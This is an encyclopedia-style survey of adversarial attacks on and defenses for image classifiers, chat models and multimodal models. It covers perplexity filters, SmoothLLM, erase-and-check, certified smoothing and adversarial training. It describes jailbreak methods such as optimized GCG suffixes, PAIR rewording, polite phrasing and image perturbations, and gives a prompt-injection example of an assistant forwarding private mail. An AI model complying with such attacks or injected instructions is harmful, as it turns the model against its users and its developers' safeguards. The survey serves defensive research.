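# Defenses and adversarial training for robust large language and multimodal models

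## Background: attacks on image classifiers and on chat models, 2013 to 2023

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted outputs when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Since 2023, much of the research has focused on large language models, which generate text, and multimodal models, which also take in images or sound. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons, and people who attack chat models usually try to get past these refusals.

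Some defenses screen or alter the input before it reaches the model. Others train the model differently so that attacks lose their effect, or use separate programs to check its inputs and outputs. Nearly all of them have forerunners in the work on images, which produced one method that held up, though with drawbacks, and many that failed.

### How a small change flips an answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of examples, the network classified all the altered pictures as ostriches, though they looked unchanged to a person.

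Random noise is much less effective than deliberately chosen changes. When noise made handwritten digits hard for a person to read, the network still classified about half of them correctly, but deliberate changes less than a tenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the deliberately altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. This effect, called transfer, lets an attacker prepare a picture using their own model and use it against one whose inner workings they have never seen.

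Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the main cause of adversarial examples is that networks behave too much like linear functions, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose every weight has size 0.1 and the attacker shifts every number by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each shift is too small to notice, yet the sum moves by about 9.2. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by 0.2 or less. The same account explains transfer, in which an image made to fool one network also fools another, since networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights.

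### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which defines what the attacker may change, what access they have to the model, and how much computation or how many queries they may use. For images, the limit on change is usually a number. The most common limit allows no pixel value to change by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which researchers write as an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. An ℓ2 bound limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access has only its inputs and outputs.

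Researchers limit the size of the change because a large enough change defeats any classifier. A small change should leave a picture's content the same, so a model that switches its answer is wrong. Researchers can then compare defenses by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Real attackers have no reason to respect the 8/255 limit, so resisting changes within it is a minimum requirement, and a model that meets it may still fail in other ways.

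### Adversarial training

The method that held up is adversarial training, in which a model trains on attacks generated against it along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

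Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the change to the picture, and ε the limit on the size of that change. The loss L increases as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's choice of the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over pictures drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice of the weights that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

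In each round, the training program takes a batch of pictures and adds a random change within the bound to each. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would make the answer worse. It moves each pixel a small fixed step in the harmful direction and brings any pixel that has left the permitted range back within it. It repeats the gradient computation and the step, typically ten times. This search is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and "projected" refers to bringing pixels back into range. The program then updates the weights once to make the model more likely to give the correct labels for the altered pictures. It starts a new search for the next batch, using the updated weights.

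Adversarial training depends on how well the search finds the inner maximum. Gradient steps can stop at a local maximum even when a higher one exists. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting the search from 100,000 random points around a single picture, and they repeated the test for several pictures. The maxima they found had nearly equal loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse changes. The experiments support this conjecture but don't provide a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the outcome. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, reached a robust accuracy of 46%.

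### The record of image defenses

Most rival defenses were broken soon after publication. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them worked by making the gradient unusable, for example with random transformations of the image or processing steps that have no useful derivative. This hindered gradient-based attacks but did not remove the adversarial examples. By approximating the missing gradients, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these defenses completely and one partly. The six, tested on their own, ended with accuracies between 0% and 9%. Adversarial training did not rely on unusable gradients, and Mądry's model kept 47% accuracy under attack, in line with the original claim.

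Researchers concluded that they should replace static attacks, which are fixed in advance, with adaptive ones, which the tester adjusts to the particular defense. By 2020 almost every new defense came with an adaptive test by its own developers, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them using only known tools. Most of the thirteen added no robustness at all. Their developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking what would break the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because each defense needs its own attack.

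That conclusion limits what any standard test can establish. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Francesco Croce and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores defended image models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. These scores are best read as upper limits on robustness. The maintainers also ask outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

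Adversarial training held up in these tests, but it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training on ℓ∞ changes alone gives only limited protection when the attacker measures the size of a change differently. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore attacks leaderboard models under several measures of size, because testing with only one can hide the worst failures.

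Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 bound classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack and 93.6% without an attack, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% without an attack. Among pairs with exactly the same architecture, the robust model's accuracy on ordinary pictures was lower by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the bound. The leaderboard has no models newer than 2024.

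Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a ten-step search makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. Their best model, which reached 74% robust accuracy, needed 300 million synthetic images. Extrapolating from many such runs, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They also predicted that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

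Part of that ceiling comes from the threat model. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so people misclassified them too. Even for pictures, then, limiting pixel changes is an imperfect way to ensure that the attacked version still shows the same thing.

### Chat models in 2023

A chat model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its reply one token at a time. Developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. Soon after the first public chatbots appeared, users found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They wrote these by hand, and it was unclear whether an automatic search would do better.

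In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried the best text attacks then available on Vicuna, an open model with alignment training. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, was at most 8%. To find out whether the attacks were simply weak, the team tested them on an older and weaker model, using cases where a brute-force search had already found a working input. The stronger of the two attacks found one in only 11% of these cases, and in 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. The low success rate on Vicuna was therefore no evidence of safety, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would succeed.

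*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that automatically optimized text could make chat models comply with requests they had been trained to refuse. It elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna. Text optimized on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. Zou and colleagues did not expect image research to supply a ready remedy. They observed that the best image defenses are rarely deployed because they require a lot of computation, reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs and stop only a narrow range of attacks.

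Carlini and colleagues also distinguished jailbreaks from prompt injections by who attacks whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break the developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against the user's intent. For example, an assistant that handles someone's mail might forward private messages to a stranger. Unlike a jailbreaker, the author of a prompt injection may have to keep the user from noticing the attack. Success is also easier to define for a prompt injection, because it depends only on whether the assistant took the intended action, such as sending the message.

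### Why text differs from images

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. Each token does have a numerical form inside the model, its embedding, and a gradient can show which direction to move it. But the resulting point generally doesn't correspond to any token, so the attacker has to pick real tokens and run the model to test them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that human experts still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do.

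This both helps and hinders defenders. Optimized text tends to be gibberish, so it can be detected by perplexity filters, which measure how improbable a text is. But adversarial training has to run the search again for every batch, which is impractical when each search takes a lot of compute, so adversarial training of language models has had to use substitutes for the inner maximum that take less. And when a search fails, as in the tests by Carlini and colleagues, the reason may only be that the attack was weak.

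Bounding the attack is a deeper problem. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it, so counting altered tokens does not limit changes in meaning the way a pixel bound of 8/255 roughly does for images. Rando and colleagues add that it is unclear what purpose a bound would serve for jailbreaks. An image classifier needs one because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog changes the correct answer, and so is not an attack. A chat model should never give out instructions for a weapon, whatever the input, so every possible text counts as a permitted attack, and the set over which the min-max formula takes its maximum has no natural limit.

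Rando and colleagues are not convinced that chat models are easier to defend than image classifiers. The argument is that a classifier must answer "guacamole" for some pictures and never for others, whereas a chat model only has to keep certain outputs out of every conversation. But a user can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless. There is also no formal definition of a harmful answer, so researchers mostly use another language model to classify answers, and that model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Chat models also have no simple counterpart to a classifier's ordinary accuracy. A model that refuses everything passes any jailbreak test, so an evaluation must also count false positives, the harmless requests that a defense blocks.

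### Images as a way into chat models

Image inputs expose multimodal models to the kind of gradient attack that worked easily on classifiers. The model converts a picture into embeddings and feeds them to the language model alongside the text. An attacker with the weights can therefore follow the gradient from the model's reply back to the pixels and adjust them directly, without having to search for the right tokens. In the same 2023 study, Carlini and colleagues attacked open multimodal models this way and made them produce toxic text in 100% of attempts. They made only small changes to the images, though they started from random noise rather than photographs. Some of the models had the kind of refusal training that had resisted the text attacks.

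These were white-box attacks, and image jailbreaks transfer unreliably to models that the attacker cannot inspect. Attacks that make a model misperceive an image transfer more reliably. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available vision models to craft slight changes to images, then showed the altered images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make a system mistake one person for another or overlook explicit content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. The techniques had been known for about a decade. Refusal training does not protect against these attacks, because the model breaks no rule by answering honestly about an image that it perceives differently from the user.

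By the end of 2024, researchers were treating the two fields as one. *The 3rd New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024) is the call for papers for the AdvML-Frontiers workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its topics included defensive strategies and adversarial training for large multimodal models, along with provably robust methods.

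## Filters, random edits and guarantees on the input, from 2023

The simplest defenses leave the chat model unchanged and work on the prompt. A filter can block a suspicious prompt, and a program can rewrite the prompt or compare the model's answers to several altered copies. Some of these methods come with formal guarantees, but these differ widely in the attacks they cover and the assumptions they require.

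### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Perplexity filters target the gibberish in the optimized suffixes of Zou and colleagues. For a text X of n tokens, the definition of perplexity is

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from 20 equally likely tokens.

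Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that blocks every prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, Zou's collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that only added gibberish would trigger the filter. A long fluent prompt can keep the average perplexity low even if it contains a short stretch of gibberish, so they also tested a windowed version, which splits the prompt into ten-token chunks and blocks it if any chunk is too improbable.

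Across five open models, the windowed filter caught every suffix that the attacker had optimized without regard to the filter, and the basic one missed at most 1%. But the basic filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed one 8.9%. If a million harmless requests and a thousand attacks came in, the windowed filter would flag about 89,000 of the harmless requests, so even if it caught every attack, about 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. Jain and colleagues thought the false positive rate was far too high to reject flagged prompts outright, and suggested sending them on to other defenses.

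The attacker also searched for suffixes with low perplexity. The search algorithms of 2023 handled this poorly, because the more weight the search gave to low perplexity, the less often the suffix worked. The best compromise, a ten-token suffix, succeeded in 52% of attempts and got past the windowed filter in 32%.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that attacks known as AutoDAN get past perplexity filters by using natural-looking text instead of gibberish. In another attack, PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewords the harmful request, for instance by making it part of a story, until the target model complies. Every window of such a prompt is about as predictable as ordinary prose, so a perplexity threshold low enough to catch it would also block ordinary prompts.

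Paraphrasing is meant to remove the attack rather than detect it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword each prompt before the target model saw it. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests with no suffix. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions dropped by 10 to 15%. An attacker with white-box access to the paraphraser can get around this defense. The team found an input that made a Llama 2 paraphraser reproduce a ten-token adversarial string exactly.

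Rewriting the input can weaken a model's refusals. When Jain and colleagues randomly split tokens into smaller pieces, adversarial suffixes worked less often on Vicuna (52% instead of 79%), but plain harmful requests succeeded more often (11% instead of 6%). Refusal training had apparently prepared the model mainly for text split in the usual way.

### SmoothLLM: a vote over altered copies

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10% of an optimized suffix's characters could push its success rate below 1%. Their defense makes N copies of the prompt and randomly alters a share q of the characters in each. The edits can fall anywhere in the prompt because the defense can't detect where a suffix begins. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge decides which answers comply with a harmful request. If more than half do, the user gets one of those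 answers; otherwise, one of the rest.

Randomly replacing characters in more than six copies of the prompt cut the success rate of optimized suffixes from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Using two copies, which takes one extra query, cut it to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

The certificate for this defense gives the probability that the vote goes the right way. Let α be the chance that a single altered copy resists the attack. Then

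$$\Pr[\text{defense succeeds}] = \sum_{j\,\ge\,N/2}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-j}\,\alpha^{j}$$

Here j is the number of copies that resist. With N = 10, j must be at least five for the defense to succeed. The probability of success is 0.99 if α is 0.8, and 0.37 if α is 0.4. Voting therefore helps when a typical copy resists but hurts otherwise.

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if any k or more of the suffix's characters are changed and works otherwise. In their Llama 2 tests, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, so an attack that breaks after five changes would almost always fail. But nobody can know k for an attack that doesn't exist yet. The certificate covers attacks that are fragile in this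 way, and attackers can look for ones that survive more changes.

Rephrased requests, such as PAIR prompts, withstand random edits better because they work through their meaning, which survives a few typos. There may be no small number k of character changes that reliably makes a PAIR prompt fail. SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. The average reduction across four models was 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

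Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption directly and found that it fails even for optimized suffixes. As more characters change, the success rate falls exponentially but levels off above zero. The fitted floor on Llama 2 was 1.3% for scattered changes and 4.3% for changes in one block, and it was generally higher for PAIR. They therefore assume only that an attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε, which gives

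$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\cdot\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ altered characters fall in the suffix}]$$

In the paper's worked example, with k = 6 and ε = 0.05, ten copies are enough for a 95% chance of stopping optimized suffixes on Llama 2.

This bound is more realistic, but it still depends on the attacks used to estimate ε. The estimate also averages over many suffixes. If 5% of suffixes survived every edit and the rest survived none, the average would be the same, but voting would not stop that 5%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random edits.

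Character edits also make harmless prompts harder to understand. With 5% of characters altered in each of 20 copies, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, replaced the character edits with changes that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations, and trained a small network to choose among them for each prompt. A summary, for example, can remove the fictional story around a harmful request. When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 76% without a defense and 48% with the best version of SmoothLLM. Vicuna's score for following instructions fell only slightly, from 46.8% to 44.2%. The paper supports the method with test results but no proof.

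### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues found a guarantee that assumes nothing about how fragile an attack is. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Against suffixes, it runs the filter on the full prompt, then removes tokens one at a time from the end, up to d tokens, and runs the filter after each removal. It blocks the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

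Suppose an attacker takes a harmful prompt P and appends a suffix s of at most d tokens. At some point the procedure will have erased exactly s, and what is left is P. If the filter recognizes P as harmful, the procedure blocks the attacked prompt, whatever s contains and however the attacker found it. Averaged over a set of harmful prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P}[\text{filter}(P)] \qquad \text{for all } |s|\le d$$

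where both functions equal 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "harmless". The certified detection rate is thus at least the filter's accuracy on clean prompts, and measuring it takes no attacks at all. It was 92% when Llama 2 served as the filter and 100% for DistilBERT, a small classifier that the team had trained for the task and tested on 120 prompts. Without the erasing step, suffixes of 20 tokens got every harmful prompt past the same DistilBERT classifier.

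The price depends on where the attacker may add tokens. A suffix of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks. If the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere, the procedure has to try every possible combination. For up to three added tokens and a received prompt of 50 tokens, that is

$$1+\binom{50}{1}+\binom{50}{2}+\binom{50}{3}=1+50+1{,}225+19{,}600=20{,}876$$

checks. With DistilBERT, covering two scattered tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt and covering six took 28 seconds. Each check is also another chance of a false positive. If every check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would flag about 2% of them and 20,876 would flag practically all. In reality the errors overlap, and the team trained DistilBERT on partly erased prompts to reduce them, so that it still passed 99% of harmless prompts with six tokens erased.

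When checking for suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check passed 97 to 98% of the harmless prompts that Kumar and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. It may pass fewer harmless prompts from other sources. In tests by Ji and colleagues on standard instruction sets, it cut Vicuna's instruction-following score from 46.8% to 22.9%, a drop they attribute to false positives.

The guarantee also covers only additions. A reworded request doesn't contain the original one, so erasing parts of it can't recover the original. In the same tests, 28% of PAIR attacks and 60% of AutoDAN attacks against the defended Vicuna succeeded.

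### Randomized smoothing for text and images

SmoothLLM takes its voting step from randomized smoothing, a method for certifying image classifiers. That method makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label the classifier gives most often. A small change to the picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If a share p of the copies gets the winning label, no change with an ℓ2 size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 1.16. The proof holds for any classifier and any attack within the radius, whereas SmoothLLM's certificate needs an assumption about the attack.

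Gaussian noise can't be applied to tokens, but random deletion can take its place. If the deletions happen to remove every token in which two texts differ, the remaining texts are identical and the classifier gives them the same label. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) uses this overlap to certify that a text classifier's label, such as the topic of a news article, won't change when a limited number of tokens are inserted, deleted or replaced. It adjusts the share of deleted tokens to the length of the text, since long texts can usually lose more.

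Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. That amounts to only about five more permitted edits, because with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens and a text of a few hundred, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million. The certificate holds with high statistical confidence and makes no assumption about the attacker's method, but it applies to a classifier's label, not to what a chat model writes.

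Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to guarantee refusals themselves. They hide a random selection of the user's tokens, fine-tune the model to judge requests from the rest, and take a vote over many copies of the request with different tokens hidden. The certificate is supposed to cover a limited number of changed tokens, assuming the attacker can't alter the system prompt or the chat template. With 70% of the tokens visible, they report that certificates for Llama 3 cover an average of 14.6 changed tokens against optimized suffixes.

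Their proof doesn't support that figure. If an attacker changes one token and each copy shows 70% of the tokens, the changed token is visible in 70% of the copies. In the worst case, all those votes flip, leaving at most 30% for the right verdict. Certifying even a single change therefore requires hiding more than half of the tokens. The theorem mistakenly states a weaker condition than its proof establishes, and even that condition would allow at most seven changes with the 100,000 copies they used. With only 10% of the tokens visible, the proof does allow a few changes, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 34%, compared with 68% when nearly all tokens were visible. The measured drop in attack success, from 84.2% to 1.2%, doesn't depend on the proof, but it isn't a guarantee.

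An attacker may alter both the image and the text given to a multimodal model. Separate certificates for each don't guarantee robustness when both change, because two changes that are harmless on their own can change the verdict when combined. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) derived a joint certificate by adding Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replacing tokens in the text. It covers the "unsafe" verdict of LLaVA-Guard, which screens images and text together. They tested it on memes whose image and caption each passed as safe alone but not together.

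The certified changes are small. On 100 examples for which at least one of the compared methods could certify something, the joint certificate covered about three appended tokens on average. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the average was 0.33, because changing one or two words often makes an unsafe prompt safe. With five or more appended tokens, the method certified almost nothing, while optimized suffixes typically have 20. It also took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 data-center chip.

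Even these results depend on a very cautious rule, which treats an input as unsafe if the classifier flags more than about one in 22,000 noisy copies of it. A harmless input therefore passes only if the classifier accepts almost every copy. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### How hard detection is in principle

Theory also suggests that filters have limits. Jain and colleagues cite 2022 work by Florian Tramèr, which implies that finding a strong detector of adversarial examples should be as hard as finding a robust model, the problem that adversarial training tries to solve. This fits the history of image defenses, in which attackers broke one detector after another.

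The result is about how hard a strong detector is to find, not whether one exists. It also doesn't rule out weaker filters that make attacks take too much computation, or whose details the attacker doesn't know. Jain and colleagues argue that researchers should limit attackers of language models by computation, not by how much they change the input, and should mostly assume that the filter's weights are secret. For optimized suffixes, the defender needs far fewer queries than the attacker. Robey and colleagues put the standard search at about 256,000 queries for one suffix, while SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 per prompt. But PAIR produces fluent attacks in about "twenty queries", the figure in its paper's title, so the defender has no such advantage against them.

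## Training the model itself to resist, from 2024

Filters and random edits work poorly against fluent attacks such as PAIR, so researchers have also tried to train models that refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. Adversarial training was the natural starting point because it had worked for image classifiers, but it took a lot of computation. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the suffix search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, takes about 20 minutes on an A100 data-center chip to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters, and adversarial training needs thousands of attacks. Jain and colleagues had tried a simpler form in 2023, without success.

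### R2D2: training on text attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by reusing attacks. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. In each round, the training program draws eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. Every 50 rounds, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The full run of 500 rounds took 16 hours on eight A100 chips, or 128 chip-hours. Searching from scratch for all 4,000 attacks would have taken about 1,300 chip-hours.

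Each update minimizes the sum of three losses:

$$L = -\log\bigl(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\bigr)\;-\;\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\;+\;L_{\text{chat}}$$

Here x is the attacked prompt, t is the harmful text the attack is meant to produce, and r is a fixed refusal. The first term makes the harmful text less likely, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The third is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which keeps the model from refusing everything.

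GCG succeeded against the resulting model in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 30 to 32% for two Llama 2 chat models, the most robust alternatives. The training helped much less against attacks unlike GCG. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that PAIR still succeeded against the R2D2 model 59.9% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a comparable model with ordinary refusal training. The R2D2 model also became worse at conversation. On MT-Bench, a standard test, Mazeika and colleagues gave it 6.0 out of 10 and the comparison model 6.5. Zou and colleagues measured 7.6 for the comparison model, which would make the loss about three times as large.

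Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, also found that the R2D2 model refused the instruction "Tell me a story" but complied when they phrased it as a polite question. The same was true of harmful requests, so polite phrasing alone could get past the refusal. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse the command form as well as the harmful content. Common knowledge tests had not revealed this because testers usually run them without the chat template, the markers that surround a user's message in normal use.

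Even with the reused attacks, R2D2 still took a lot of compute. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that on Llama 2 7B, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests without any attack. Pass counts overstate the difference in practice, because a chip can process many passes in parallel. R2D2 needed over 700 times as many passes as the paper's own method, but only about 36 times as many chip-hours.

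### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens altogether. Their attack adds a small vector to the embedding of each token in the prompt, and the result doesn't have to correspond to any real text. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient, as with pixels. The training objective, which they call CAT, is

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\bigr]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\bigr]$$

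where y is a refusal, ŷ a harmful answer, and u and a an ordinary prompt and its answer. The perturbation δ* is the one that makes the harmful answer most likely, subject to a limit ε on the ℓ2 size of the change to each embedding. This is a version of the min-max objective used for images, except that the attacker aims for a particular answer instead of just raising the loss.

Ten gradient steps are enough to find a perturbation. That takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for an R2D2 attack, and the whole training run took 299 times fewer passes than R2D2's. On one A100, a single weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2.

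The limit ε was only 5 to 10% of the typical length of an embedding, generally too little to turn one token into another. The model therefore never trains on a real text attack and is not guaranteed to resist one. In tests on five small models, much of the robustness carried over to text attacks. On Zephyr 7B, PAIR succeeded in 10% of attempts after CAT and 40% after R2D2. Fine-tuning without perturbations brought no improvement, so the gain came from the perturbations. But PAIR still often succeeded against two of the other models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini.

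A variant called CAPO drops the harmless conversations from training and instead penalizes the model for moving too far from its original answer probabilities. With CAPO, Phi-3-mini resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate of any one attack could be as high as 7%. Larger perturbations during training made models more robust but lowered their scores on knowledge questions.

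Work from 2026 partly explains why training on embeddings protects against text attacks, and improves the method. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves that training with larger embedding perturbations lowers an upper bound on a simplified linear transformer's error under input attacks. A training penalty derived from the proof also gave real models a better balance of robustness and usefulness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) presents WARDEN, which gives more weight to the attacks that the model handles worst. This cut the average attack success rate against a CAPO-trained Mistral 7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one WARDEN variant reduced attack success to zero, but the model then passed only 65% of a set of harmless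 queries.

### Does a larger model help?

Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between model size and how hard a model was to attack within six model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed much more between families, which suggests that training data and methods matter more than size.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the question over a wider range of sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They worked mostly with classifiers, such as spam filters, because success is easy to define for them and even tiny models do well when not under attack. Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On movie reviews, GCG nearly always fooled the smallest model but fooled the 12-billion-parameter one less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded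 more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one.

Adversarial training helped at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer attack examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example took more computation to process. They were also more robust to small changes in the attack. After training on attack text added at the end of a prompt, large models resisted most attacks inserted nine-tenths of the way through. No model reliably resisted attack text placed at the beginning.

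Howe and colleagues then compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. When the defender of a given model doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a 2% success rate with less than double the computation, so the attacker gains if both double. But as models grew, attacks required more computation relative to training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, though this forecast extrapolates from classifiers trained against GCG. Howe and colleagues note that more efficient training methods, such as those that perturb a model's internal activations, could shift the balance toward the defender.

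### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training moves the attack from the embeddings to the latent activations, the numbers a model computes in its inner layers. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that fine-tuning often suppresses a harmful ability without removing it, so a new kind of prompt can bring it back. Because inner layers represent more abstract features than the input does, a perturbation there might imitate the effect of many different prompts, including ones nobody has written yet.

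The method splits the model into two functions. The function f turns the prompt x into activations at some layer, and g turns those activations into a probability for each possible answer. An ordinary run computes g(f(x)). The attacker adds a perturbation δ between the two, chosen to make a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible:

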